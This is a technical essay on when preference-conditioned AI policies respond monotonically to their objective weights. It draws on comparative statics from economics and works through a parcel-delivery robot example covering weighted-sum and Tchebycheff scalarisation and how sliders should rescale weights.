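# Monotonicity guarantees for steerable AI systems from comparative statics

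## Preference-conditioned policies and what a monotonicity guarantee promises

A monotonicity guarantee for a steerable AI system is an assurance that turning a control up never moves the system's behaviour the wrong way. The controls here are weights, numbers that set how much each of several aims, such as safety, speed or helpfulness, counts in the system's decisions. Engineers in robotics and language modelling now train single systems that take these weights as an input and adjust to them without further training. Monotone comparative statics, a theory from economics, covers when the solution of an optimisation problem must rise as one of its parameters rises. If a steerable system solves, or nearly solves, the problem that its weights describe, the structure of that problem may therefore determine which way the system's behaviour has to move.

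### Objectives, returns and weights

A robot that delivers parcels along city pavements follows a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into an action, such as braking or passing a pedestrian on the left, or into probabilities over actions. Its designers score it on two objectives, safety and economy. It loses safety points for close passes and hard braking, and earns economy points for quick deliveries and a low electricity bill. The robot receives a score on each objective at every step, and the expected totals over a whole run form the policy's return vector, J = (J1, ..., JD), where D is the number of objectives. Designers usually discount later scores slightly to keep the totals finite.

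Suppose the robot has three sensible ways of working.

| Behaviour | Safety return J1 | Economy return J2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, through the square | 2 | 9 |
| Moderate, along the shopping street | 6 | 7 |
| Slow, along the canal | 9 | 2 |

None of them beats another on both counts, so someone has to say how much each objective matters by choosing a weight vector w = (w1, w2). Most work uses normalised weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, so raising the safety weight lowers the economy weight by the same amount. A scalarisation then combines the weights and returns into one number to maximise, usually the weighted sum w1·J1 + w2·J2. With a safety weight of 0.2, the fast, moderate and slow behaviours score 7.6, 6.8 and 3.4, so fast is best. At 0.5 they score 5.5, 6.5 and 5.5, so moderate is best. At 0.8 slow is best, with a score of 7.6. The best behaviour changes from fast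 to moderate at a safety weight of 1/3, and from moderate to slow at 5/8.

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that the weighted sum cannot express a strict priority of one objective over another, or reach trade-offs that lie in a dent in the frontier. For example, if the moderate behaviour had returned only 5 and 5, no weight vector would select it, because one of the other two behaviours scores at least 5.5 at every setting. Researchers still use the weighted sum because it is easy to optimise and its weights are easy to read.

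### One network for all weights

A preference-conditioned policy is a single trained decision rule, π(a | s, w), that takes both the situation s and the weight vector w as inputs and should act optimally for those weights. A manufacturer could instead train a separate policy for every weight vector, but similar weights call for similar behaviour, so each policy would have to relearn the same skills. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), on humanoid robots, describes the aim as a single policy that a user steers by changing w at test time.

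Reinforcement learning improves a system through trial and reward. In rough outline, the trainer starts each episode by drawing a random weight vector and feeding it to the network along with the sensor readings. The robot makes its delivery and collects a reward on each objective. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return on each objective separately. The trainer compares what followed an action with the critic's predictions to get an advantage for each objective, which measures how much better or worse than expected the action turned out. The trainer then multiplies these advantages by the same weights, adds them up, and makes the action more probable under those weights if the sum is positive.

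Designs differ in how they choose the training weights and feed them to the network. *PCHC* (2026), also on humanoid robots, draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to generate random shares that sum to one) and appends them to the robot's observation. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) covers the real-world application closest to the delivery robot. Its network encodes the observation and weights separately before combining them. Half of the training runs use uniformly drawn weights, and the other half use a weight vector that an algorithm has picked as worth practising.

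For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and reward models (networks that imitate human ratings) supply the scores. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the weights before the prompt as plain numbers, each after a label for its reward. During training they sample from eleven preset weight vectors, which run from all weight on one reward to all on the other in steps of a tenth. Their training objective is the weighted sum of rewards, with a penalty when the average reward vector strays too far from the weight vector, so the numbers serve partly as weights and partly as targets.

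A monotonicity guarantee about weights does not carry over to targets without change, and the guarantees below concern weights. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) puts tags in the prompt that request, say, a helpfulness score of 5, and trains the model to come as close to the requested score as it can. Suppose such a model scores 5 when the user asks for 3. If the user then asks for 4 and gets exactly 4, the score has fallen even though the model has followed the request more closely.

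The basic training loop scores each sampled weight vector separately, without comparing the network's behaviour at different weights. Any monotone response to a rising weight therefore depends on the network being close to the optimum at each setting and on the optima themselves changing monotonically with the weight, so uneven training can break it. Hindsight relabelling, a popular shortcut, replaces the requested weights with the trade-off the agent achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Relabelling then replaces every preference requested in the episode with that one narrow trade-off, and after enough repetitions the critic learns from a small cluster of weights instead of the full range.

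### Why the direction matters

Suppose it starts to rain and the robot's operator raises the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.7, but the robot then passes pedestrians more closely. The operator would naturally respond by raising the weight again, which may make things worse. A control with no effect would at least be easy to notice, and the operator could fall back on another remedy, such as switching the robot off.

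De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changes in preference produce the desired changes in behaviour. They describe it as a natural, often implicit assumption that each objective's return moves monotonically with its own weight. The usual scores for preference-conditioned policies measure how good and how varied the attainable trade-offs are, and an agent that ignores its weights entirely can still score well. They also distinguish controllability from alignment, which they define as optimising for one fixed preference that nobody changes at inference. A model could be very well aligned in this sense and still respond to a change in weight in the wrong direction.

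### Three promises

"More weight on safety gives safer behaviour" can mean at least three things, and a system can keep one of them while breaking another.

The return promise is that when the weight on an objective rises, the policy's return on that objective (its own return) does not fall. For the robot, J1 at a safety weight of 0.7 must be at least J1 at 0.5. The return on economy may fall, and normally will. Most users probably have this promise in mind, but checking it requires a trustworthy safety score and enough runs to estimate an expected total.

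The action promise is that the robot's chosen action never moves down in a stated order on actions as the safety weight rises. If slower speeds count as higher, for instance, a larger safety weight must never make the robot drive faster, which an inspector can check with a speedometer. However, the order may not match the objective. With more weight on safety, the robot might leave a crowded pavement for a fenced lane where it can safely drive faster, so its safety return rises even though the promise about speed fails. It might also slow down in the middle of a road crossing, which keeps the promise but leaves the robot in traffic for longer. For a language model, it is hard even to state an order, since two paragraphs of text have no obvious "higher" and "lower" until someone picks a feature such as length or the number of warnings.

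The distribution promise is for policies that randomise, as most trained policies do. These policies have no single action to compare, so the promise is that the probabilities shift towards higher actions, and "shift" needs a definition. Suppose the robot drives fast, at medium speed or slowly with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after the operator raises the safety weight these become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If fast counts as 0, medium as 1 and slow as 2, average caution has risen from 0.7 to 0.8, but the probability of driving slowly has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. First-order stochastic dominance, a stricter standard than a rise in the average, rules this out. It requires that, for every level of caution, the probability of reaching at least that level does not fall.

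The likelihood-ratio order is stricter still, requiring the ratio of new to old probability to rise with the action. Moving to 0.3, 0.48 and 0.22 satisfies stochastic dominance but fails the likelihood-ratio test, because the ratios are 0.6, 1.6 and 1.1. If a speed limit then removes the fast option and the robot chooses between the other two in their old proportions, it drives slowly about 31% of the time, compared with 40% under the original probabilities. The robot has become less cautious among the remaining options, which the likelihood-ratio order would have prevented. Moving to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 passes both tests.

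### On average or every time, weakly or strictly

Each promise must also specify whether it holds on average or for each input. A return vector is an average over the robot's starting situations and the random events that follow. Suppose the robot works equally often on wide and narrow streets, and a higher safety weight raises its safety return from 3 to 6 on wide streets but lowers it from 5 to 4 on narrow ones. The average rises from 4 to 5, so the promise holds on average. But the robot became more dangerous for people who live on the narrow streets when its operator asked for more safety, and only a promise for each input would have protected them.

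The same issue arises in language models for individual prompts. The monotone relation that He and colleagues report between weights and rewards holds for rewards averaged over many prompts, so individual prompts could still go the other way. Guo and colleagues note that one tag setting cannot balance the trade-offs across different scenarios. For example, a request for maximum helpfulness means something different when the user's question is dangerous. Results can also be averaged over the weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as an expected value over weight vectors, which suits a summary score, but a system can score well and still respond in the wrong direction over a small range of weights.

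The other choice is between a weak guarantee and a strict one. A weak guarantee means that behaviour never moves the wrong way, and a strict guarantee adds that every increase in the weight changes the behaviour. A policy that ignores its weights satisfies the weak guarantee in all three versions and for every input, so anyone offering a monotonicity guarantee should also give other evidence that the control works.

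Requiring the strict promise does not solve the problem, because even perfect optimisation breaks it. In the table above, the moderate behaviour is the best one at every safety weight between 1/3 and 5/8, so an ideal robot does not react at all when its operator moves the weight from 0.4 to 0.6. At exactly 1/3, the fast and moderate behaviours tie, and a tiny further increase makes the safety return jump from 2 to 6. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) describe this as a general trait of weighted sums, where the best return vector for given weights may not be unique and can switch abruptly as the weights change. For a different, nonlinear scalarisation, they prove that each weight vector has exactly one best return vector and that it moves continuously with the weights, provided no weight comes too close to zero.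 Continuity removes the jumps, but the safety return can still fall as the safety weight rises.

A more workable demand is the weak promise plus separate evidence of a response over a stated change in weight, for example that safety is clearly higher at a weight of 0.8 than at 0.2. De las Heras Molins and colleagues similarly want the link from weights to returns to be predictable and also distinguishable, meaning that different preferences lead to measurably different returns. Training can encourage such differences. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term that penalises a network for behaving the same way under different weights. This term guards against a control that has no effect, but the control could still work in reverse because the term ignores the direction of the difference.

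### Comparative statics

Comparative statics compares a problem's solutions at different values of its parameters. Strulovici and Weber's *Generalized Monotonicity Analysis* cites John Hicks (1939) and Paul Samuelson (1941) for the subject, whose standard tool was long the calculus of smooth functions. Let x be the distance that the robot keeps from pedestrians, t the safety weight and f(x, t) the payoff to maximise. Sarver's *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (2023) lists four assumptions that the older method needs: a best x exists for every t; f is twice continuously differentiable; f is strictly concave in x, so that its graph is a single hump; and the best x lies strictly inside the permitted range. At the best distance x* the slope of f in x is then zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to t gives dx*/dt = −f_xt / f_xx, where the subscripts denote second derivatives.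 Concavity makes f_xx negative, so the distance grows with the safety weight exactly when f_xt is positive, meaning that a higher weight makes a little extra distance more worthwhile. Steerable systems seldom meet these assumptions. For example, the payoff has no derivative in x when a robot chooses between left and right, and it is not concave when two good routes give it two humps.

The direction comes from f_xt alone, which suggests that some of the assumptions are unnecessary. Donald Topkis developed a method that uses order instead of slopes, and his *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (1978) gave general conditions under which optimal solutions rise with a parameter. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a necessary and sufficient condition that uses only the ranking of actions, not the size of the payoffs. The method doesn't require smoothness,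 concavity or interior solutions, so it can handle discrete actions and ties. It still requires complementarity between each part of the decision and the parameter, and among the parts of the decision, as Amir and Rietzke (2025) summarize in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*. They also show that weaker conditions are enough for comparing just two settings, such as a normal and a cautious mode. The order-based results generally establish weak monotonicity, and Strulovici and Weber, like some earlier economists, return to derivatives when they want strict monotonicity.

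## What exact optimisation guarantees about the return of the weighted objective

The return promise is the easiest of the three to prove. It has a very short proof when the system maximises a weighted sum exactly and its operator raises one weight while leaving the others unchanged.

### Adding two inequalities

Let J be the return vector of a best policy at weights w, and J' that of a best policy at weights w'. The policy that earns J' was also available at w, so it can't have scored higher there than the policy the system chose:

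w·J ≥ w·J'

The policy that earns J was likewise available at w', so

w'·J' ≥ w'·J

Adding the two lines and collecting terms gives

(w' − w)·(J' − J) ≥ 0

Suppose only the safety weight rises, by an amount d. Then the first entry of w' − w is d and the others are zero, so the inequality becomes d·(J1' − J1) ≥ 0. Since d is positive, J1' is at least J1, so the safety return has not fallen.

When the delivery robot's safety and economy weights are both 0.5, the moderate behaviour scores 6.5 and the slow one 5.5. If the operator raises only the safety weight, to 1, slow scores 10 and moderate 9.5. The winning margin is 1.0 at the first weights and 0.5 at the second. These add up to 1.5, which is exactly the weight rise of 0.5 times the safety gain of 3. A robot that always picks the best behaviour never has a negative margin, so the product of weight rise and safety gain can't be negative either.

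The proof assumes nothing about actions, streets or the shape of the frontier. It holds whether the feasible policies are a list of three or every setting of a neural network, and even if the frontier has dents. It also allows ties, because it works for any best policy at w and any best policy at w'. Ties between policies with different returns are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, prove that for almost every weight vector all the best solutions share one return vector, whatever the feasible set looks like. With two objectives, the exceptions occur at no more than countably many ratios between the weights. The robot has two, at safety-to-economy ratios of 1/2 and 5/3.

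Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Normalising the weights is therefore harmless with two objectives, because moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) has the same effect as raising the safety weight alone from 0.5 to about 1.17. With three or more objectives, the outcome depends on how the decrease is divided among the other weights.

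*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2023) proves the two-objective case for costs instead of returns. The algorithm it extends searches for good trade-offs by taking two neighbouring solutions and choosing the next weight vector perpendicular to the line between them. For the robot's fast and slow behaviours, (2, 9) and (9, 2), the resulting weights are equal and select the moderate behaviour. Monotonicity ensures that each new solution lies between its two neighbours, so the search never has to revisit the region outside them.

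### Weights as prices

Economists have long called this inequality the law of supply. A firm chooses a production plan z, which lists outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones, to maximise its profit p·z at market prices p. The robot's problem has the same form, with weights in place of prices and return vectors in place of production plans. Krishnamoorthy and Kushnir (2022), in *A Simple Characterization of Supply Correspondences*, write the law as (p − p')·(z − z') ≥ 0 and prove it by the same addition.

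The safety weights also bound how much the rest of the score falls when safety improves. Let R be the weighted score from everything except safety. The optimality inequality at the old weights implies that R falls by at least the old safety weight times the safety gain, and the one at the new weights implies that it falls by at most the new safety weight times the gain. When the robot moved from moderate to slow, its safety score rose by 3 and its economy score fell from 3.5 to 1. That loss of 2.5 lies between 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 1 × 3 = 3.

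Krishnamoorthy and Kushnir's main result is the converse. If a firm's responses satisfy the law of supply and depend only on price ratios, then they maximise profit over some convex set of plans. In the robot's terms, the key step is to compare w with a scaled-down copy of w', λw'. Scaling doesn't change the response, so (w − λw')·(J − J') ≥ 0 for every positive λ, and letting λ go to zero gives w·J ≥ w·J'. The system's behaviour at each setting therefore scores at least as well, under that setting's weights, as its behaviour at any other setting. This doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a robot that knows only two poor routes satisfies it by always picking whichever scores higher under the current weights.

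The shrinking step matters because a system can satisfy the inequality at every pair of normalised weights without being an exact optimiser. For example, if a robot's returns equal its normalised weights, it earns (0.6, 0.4) at weights (0.6, 0.4), and every pair of normalised settings satisfies the inequality. Yet at weights (0.6, 0.4) the robot scores 0.52, and it would have scored 0.58 with the behaviour it shows at (0.9, 0.1).

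### The best score as a function of the weights

The result can also be seen by graphing V(w), the best weighted score available at weights w. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that each policy's score is a linear function of the weights, and that V, the maximum of these functions, is piecewise linear and convex. With the economy weight fixed at 1, the robot's graph is a line with two bends.

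| Safety weight | Best behaviour | Best score V | Slope of V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/2 | Fast | 2·w1 + 9 | 2 |
| 1/2 to 5/3 | Moderate | 6·w1 + 7 | 6 |
| Above 5/3 | Slow | 9·w1 + 2 | 9 |

The slope in each row is the safety return of the best behaviour. The slope of a convex function never falls from left to right, so the safety return never falls either, which is the return promise. Where V has a single slope, economists call the equality between slope and quantity Hotelling's lemma. Wolitzky's *Monotone Comparative Statics, with Applications to Producer Theory* lists it beside the law of supply.

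When several weights can change, the slope becomes a vector. A vector J is a subgradient of V at w if V(w') ≥ V(w) + J·(w' − w) for every w'. Any return vector J that is optimal at w is a subgradient there, because its policy would score w'·J at w', which equals the right-hand side, and the best score at w', V(w'), is at least as high. Where V bends, there are more subgradients than behaviours. For example, at a safety weight of 1/2, every weighted average of (2, 9) and (6, 7) is a subgradient, and the robot can achieve any of these averages by choosing between fast and moderate at random before each run. If the feasible set includes these mixtures and its own boundary, the subgradients at w are exactly the return vectors that are optimal at w.

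*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that V is convex and piecewise linear for each starting state, not just on average. If a robot is optimal from every starting state, the return guarantee therefore holds for each of them. The earlier robot, which became more dangerous on narrow streets while its average improved, can't have been optimal on both kinds of street.

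### Cycles of weights

Exact optimisation implies something stronger than the pairwise inequality. Take a list of weight vectors w(1), ..., w(n) with optimal return vectors J(1), ..., J(n), and compare each return vector with the next one on the list, going back to the start at the end. Since J(i) is optimal at w(i), it scores at least as well there as its successor does. Adding all n comparisons gives

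w(1)·(J(1) − J(2)) + w(2)·(J(2) − J(3)) + ... + w(n)·(J(n) − J(1)) ≥ 0

This condition is cyclical monotonicity. For n = 2 it is the law of supply, but longer cycles can fail when every pair passes. Suppose a robot with a third objective, comfort, earns these returns at three extreme settings:

| All weight on | Safety | Economy | Comfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Economy | 3 | 5 | 6 |
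| Comfort | 6 | 3 | 5 |

(w' − w)·(J' − J) equals 1 for each of the three pairs, so the pairwise inequality holds. But each comparison in the cycle from safety to comfort to economy and back to safety is 5 − 6 = −1, so the sum is −3.

The fault here is clear without checking a cycle, since the robot is safer on its comfort setting than on its safety setting. The cycle condition becomes useful when the system also maximises a term that no weight multiplies, such as a penalty for leaving a reference model. Such a term could justify accepting a safety return of 5 when 6 is available, but it cancels when one adds up the comparisons in a pair or a longer cycle. The law of supply therefore still holds with the extra term, and a cycle sum of −3 means that no fixed term could explain the table.

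The pairwise law sometimes implies the cyclic one. Chambers and Echenique's *A characterization of combinatorial demand* (2016) shows this for a buyer who chooses among finitely many bundles of goods, provided the pairwise law holds across all prices and not only at three of them. Krishnamoorthy and Kushnir drop the finiteness condition for responses that depend only on ratios. They note that in all the standard examples where the pairwise law holds but the cyclic one fails, the response depends on more than ratios.

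If returns vary smoothly with the weights, exact optimisation makes the matrix of derivatives ∂Ji/∂wj symmetric and positive semidefinite. Its diagonal entries, which measure the effect of each weight on its own return, are therefore never negative. Symmetry means that a small rise in the comfort weight changes the safety return at the same rate as a small rise in the safety weight changes the comfort return. Partovi and Caputo (2013), in *A Complete Method of Comparative Statics for Optimization Problems*, trace matrices of this kind to work on consumer choice by Antonelli in 1886 and Slutsky in 1915.

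### When the policy is only nearly optimal

No trained network is exactly optimal at every weight. Let e be the optimality gap at w, so that the policy's weighted score falls short of the best achievable score by e, and let e' be the gap at w'. The two inequalities become

w·J ≥ w·J' − e and w'·J' ≥ w'·J − e'

and adding them gives (w' − w)·(J' − J) ≥ −(e + e'). If only one weight rises, by d, then

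J1' ≥ J1 − (e + e')/d

So the own return can fall, but by no more than (e + e')/d. The bound has a counterpart in convex analysis, where an ε-subgradient is a vector that meets the subgradient condition up to an error ε. *Fixed points in the family of convex representations of a maximal monotone operator* (Svaiter, 2003) gives the same inequality for any two such vectors, with the sum of their errors on the right-hand side.

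With gaps of 0.05 at both settings, the return can fall by at most 0.2 when the weight rises by 0.5, but by up to 1.0 when the weight rises by 0.1. The guarantee is weakest for small increases, which is awkward because a careful operator adjusts a control in small steps.

A robot can reach the bound exactly, even when its weighted score is almost optimal. Suppose it has two behaviours with returns A = (6, 5.9) and B = (5, 7), where the safety return comes first. At weights (0.5, 0.5), A scores 5.95 and B scores 6. At (0.6, 0.5), A scores 6.55 and B scores 6.5. A robot that uses A at the lower safety weight and B at the higher one is 0.05 below the best score each time, a gap of less than 1%, yet raising the safety weight lowers its safety return from 6 to 5.

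The falls can't accumulate, though. Suppose the operator raises the weight from 0.5 to 1.0 in five equal steps and the gap is 0.05 throughout. The return may fall by up to 1.0 on any single step. But the inequality also applies to the endpoints, which are 0.5 apart, so the total fall is at most 0.2. If the return falls by more than that on one step, rises on other steps must make up the difference.

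Economists meet the same difficulty with people who don't bother to optimise. *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions* (Chetty, 2012) measures this friction by the utility loss people tolerate, and uses that loss and the size of the price change to bound their underlying response to prices. When researchers use tax changes to study how much employed people work, ignoring the change typically costs those people less than 1% of their earnings. They may then fail to react for reasons that have little to do with their preferences, and a few large price changes reveal more than many small ones.

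The gap is hard to measure in practice because it depends on the best achievable score, which nobody knows for a large problem. Expected utility, a common measure in this field, also leaves out part of the gap. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, expected utility is calculated from the best of all the solutions the agent has shown for each weight, not the one it used at that weight. A robot that drove fast at high safety weights and slowly at low ones could therefore get the highest possible score.

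The gap can also be large in some situations even when its average is small. If narrow streets make up 1% of the robot's runs and all of its error occurs there, an overall average gap of 0.05 means the gap averages 5 on those streets. The bound on the average return still holds, but it gives people on those streets almost no protection.

### Other ways of combining the objectives

The weighted sum can't reach every trade-off, so it would be useful to know whether the guarantee also holds under a different scalarisation. We can find out by reducing the choice of a policy to the choice of one number.

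Let x be the own return, and let h(x) be the best score that the other objectives can contribute when the own return is x. Choosing a policy then amounts to choosing x to maximise w1·x + h(x). Wolitzky does the same for a firm, which chooses an output x to maximise px − c(x), where c(x) is the lowest cost of producing x. The function c captures all the complications, such as how many inputs there are and how they interact, and h does the same for the robot.

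The gain from a higher level x' over a lower level x is w1·(x' − x) + h(x') − h(x), which grows with w1. This property is called increasing differences, and Topkis's theorem implies that the best x rises with the weight, whatever the shape of h. The same reasoning covers any score of the form u(x, w1) + h(x) in which u has increasing differences. For example, a designer might use u(x, w1) = w1·√x if extra safety matters less once the robot is already safe.

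Tchebycheff scalarisation instead minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point z, the maximum over i of wi·(zi − Ji), where z is at least as good as anything attainable on every objective. Its main attraction is that it can find any Pareto optimal policy (one that no other policy beats on some objective without losing on another), even in a non-convex part of the Pareto front (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026, *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*).

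With an ideal point of (10, 10), the fast, moderate and slow behaviours have safety and economy shortfalls of (8, 1), (4, 3) and (1, 8). If the economy weight is 1, minimising the largest weighted shortfall selects fast up to a safety weight of 3/8, moderate from there to 2, and slow above 2, so the safety return again rises from 2 to 6 to 9. If the moderate behaviour returned only (5, 5), the weighted sum would never select it, but minimising the largest shortfall would still select it at equal weights, because its largest shortfall would be 5, compared with 8 for each of the others.

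To see that this holds generally, let m(x) be the smallest achievable value of the largest weighted shortfall among the other objectives when the own return is x. The robot then minimises the larger of w1·(z1 − x) and m(x). Compare two levels of own return. If the higher level has a smaller m, it is better at every positive weight. Otherwise, raising w1 worsens the lower level's score at least as much as the higher level's, because its shortfall in own return is larger and becomes the maximum at a lower w1. So once the higher level is preferred, it stays preferred as w1 rises. This is the single-crossing property, so Milgrom and Shannon's theorem applies.

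The conclusion can fail when two behaviours tie for optimal. Suppose that besides the careful version of the moderate behaviour, which returns (6, 7), the robot also has a careless version that returns (5, 7). At safety weights of 0.4 and 0.5, the economy shortfall of 3 is the largest shortfall for both versions, so both are optimal at both weights. The robot may then choose the careful version at 0.4 and the careless one at 0.5, which lowers its safety return from 6 to 5 without any error in optimisation. The weighted sum would never select the careless version at a positive safety weight. The bound of (e + e')/d also fails here, because both gaps are zero but the safety return still falls by 1.

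For exact optimisers, a fixed tie-break prevents the return from falling. The return can fall only if the system switches between two policies that are both optimal at both weights. If the system ranks tied policies by a rule that doesn't depend on the weights, such as the highest unweighted total, it can't choose one at 0.4 and the other at 0.5.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, argue that preferences control the solutions of Tchebycheff scalarisation better than those of the weighted sum. The robot illustrates one reason. Suppose that it may choose a behaviour at random before each run, and that the economy weight is fixed at 1. Under the weighted sum, the safety return still jumps from 2 to 6 as the safety weight passes 1/2. Under Tchebycheff scalarisation, the robot mixes fast and moderate to equalise the two weighted shortfalls. Its safety return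 is 2 at a safety weight of 1/8, 4 at 1/3, 5 at 1/2 and 6 at 3/4, with no jumps. The weak promise holds under both scalarisations, but Tchebycheff scalarisation also gives the operator a usable control over that range.

The maximum is hard to train on, because only the worst objective supplies a learning signal and the identity of the worst objective can change abruptly. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces it with a softened maximum. In Murillo-González and colleagues' form, the system maximises

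−μ·log Σi exp(wi·(zi − Ji)/μ)

where μ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. As μ goes to zero the formula approaches the largest shortfall, and as μ grows it approaches the weighted sum.

Maximising this expression is the same as minimising the sum of the exponentials, and w1 appears only in the exponential for objective 1. Reducing that objective's shortfall from a to b lowers the sum by exp(w1·a/μ) − exp(w1·b/μ), and this reduction strictly increases with w1 as long as no shortfall is negative. The return of objective 1 therefore never falls as w1 rises, however the system breaks ties. The careless robot is also no longer optimal, because its extra safety shortfall now always adds to the sum. Qiu and colleagues similarly prove that the smooth form can distinguish Pareto optimal policies from those that are only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy beats them on every objective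 at once.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The proof compares J and J' at both weight vectors, so the same policies must be feasible at both. When the operator raises the safety weight because it has started to rain, the rain also changes the returns that each behaviour can earn. The guarantee is that the robot is at least as safe as it would have been in the rain at the old weight, but it may still be less safe than it was on dry pavement. The comparison also fails if a manufacturer disables some routes in cautious mode or ships a different network for it.

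The objectives must also be the ones that the system optimised, measured in the same way. If the safety score counts close passes and hard braking, the theorem applies to that score and not to injuries it misses. The scalarisation has to stay the same too. Murillo-González and colleagues train for one chosen trade-off at a time, rescale the returns by the lowest and highest values seen so far, and adjust μ during training according to how strongly the objectives conflict. Those choices may well make training more stable, but two runs at different weights can end up with different scales and different values of μ. The runs have then optimised different formulas, and adding the two inequalities no longer establishes monotonicity.

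Finally, the other weights must stay fixed. If an operator raises the safety weight by 0.2 and the economy weight by 0.5, the inequality requires only that 0.2 times the change in the safety return plus 0.5 times the change in the economy return is not negative. This allows the safety return to fall by 2 if the economy return rises by 1.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the theorem constrains the other objectives only loosely. Their combined weighted score can't rise when the safety weight does, but with three objectives, one of them may improve while another gets worse. For example, the canal path could take the robot longer but give the parcels a smoother ride. The theorem constrains actions even less, because the proof doesn't refer to them, so the robot that speeds up in its fenced lane still satisfies the guarantee about return.

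## How a slider should change the weights when there are three or more objectives

With two objectives, normalising the weights preserves the guarantee that raising an objective's weight never lowers its return. With three or more, the designer has to decide which other weights fall when one rises, and some choices break the guarantee even for a perfect optimiser.

This choice arises in many systems. *Pareto Set Learning for Neural Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2022) trains one model to accept any weights that sum to one and applies it to a travelling-salesman problem with three objectives. *Divide and Learn* (2026) also uses weights that sum to one and includes hardware design problems with four objectives.

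### A perfect optimiser that becomes less safe

Suppose the delivery robot has three objectives (safety, economy and comfort) and two options. Option A returns (2, 3, 0) and option B returns (1, 0, 3).

| Weights (safety, economy, comfort) | Score of A | Score of B | Safety return of the better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

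Between the first row and the second, the safety weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5 but the safety return falls from 2 to 1, even though the robot picks the better option both times. This happens because the slider also took all the weight off economy and put 0.5 on comfort, which favours B enough to outweigh its one-point disadvantage in safety. The inequality (w' − w)·(J' − J) ≥ 0 still holds, because the safety term contributes −0.1 and the other two contribute 1.8 and 1.5.

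The failure can also follow a less drastic change, such as taking the same amount from each of the other weights, which looks fair. Suppose a comfortable route returns (6, 3, 9) for safety, economy and comfort, and a cheap one returns (5, 7, 0). At weights (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the comfortable route wins by 5.1 to 4.7. The operator then raises the safety weight to 0.5, and the slider takes 0.2 from each of the others, giving (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Now the cheap route wins by 5.3 to 5.1, and the safety return falls from 6 to 5. The change raised economy's weight from twice that of comfort to four times.

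### Shrinking the other weights in proportion

The return promise holds again if the slider shrinks all the other weights by the same factor. In the first example, economy held all the remaining weight, so it still does after the change, and the new weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), as in the last row of the table. A still wins, and the safety return stays at 2.

When the slider moves its own objective's weight from w1 to w1', it multiplies every other weight by k = (1 − w1')/(1 − w1). Dividing all the new weights by k doesn't change how they rank the options, and it restores the other weights to their old values, so only that objective's weight differs, at w1'/k. In the example, k is 5/6, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) ranks options exactly as (0.6, 0.6, 0) does. This is equivalent to raising the safety weight alone from 0.4 to 0.6, so the two-inequality proof applies.

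The argument holds only if multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the scalarisation's optimal solutions unchanged. Plain weighted sums have this property, and Bachtler (2026) uses it in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* to normalise weights without loss of generality.

No other rule works for every set of options. If raising the safety weight also changes the ratio between the economy and comfort weights, some exchange between economy and comfort is a loss at the old ratio and a gain at the new one. This is still true if the exchange also includes a tiny loss of safety. The robot therefore refuses the exchange at the lower safety weight and accepts it at the higher one, so raising the safety weight makes the robot slightly less safe.

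Decision analysts already use proportional shrinking to check how far a recommendation depends on one weight. *A Practical Procedure for Customizable One-Way Sensitivity Analysis in Additive Value Models* calls this the traditional method and proposes an alternative that gives decision makers more control, letting them set an elasticity for each weight to determine how the change is distributed. But if the elasticities alter the ratios among the other weights, raising an attribute's weight can replace the winning option with one that does worse on that attribute.

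Proportional shrinking also helps when the system is only nearly optimal. Let the optimality gaps at the two normalised settings be e and e'. Multiplying the first optimality inequality by k before adding the second gives

J1' ≥ J1 − [(1 − w1')·e + (1 − w1)·e']/(w1' − w1)

With gaps of 0.05, the safety return can fall by at most 0.55 when the safety weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the other weights had stayed fixed, it could have fallen by up to 1.0. The bound is tighter because the other weights shrink, so the safety weight rises more relative to them.

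### Scalarisations that depend on the size of the weights

Proportional shrinking also works for plain Tchebycheff scalarisation with a fixed tie-break, because doubling every weight doubles every weighted shortfall and does not change the ranking. It can fail for the smooth version, where doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the smoothing parameter μ. Shrinking the other weights therefore changes how the system trades those objectives off against one another.

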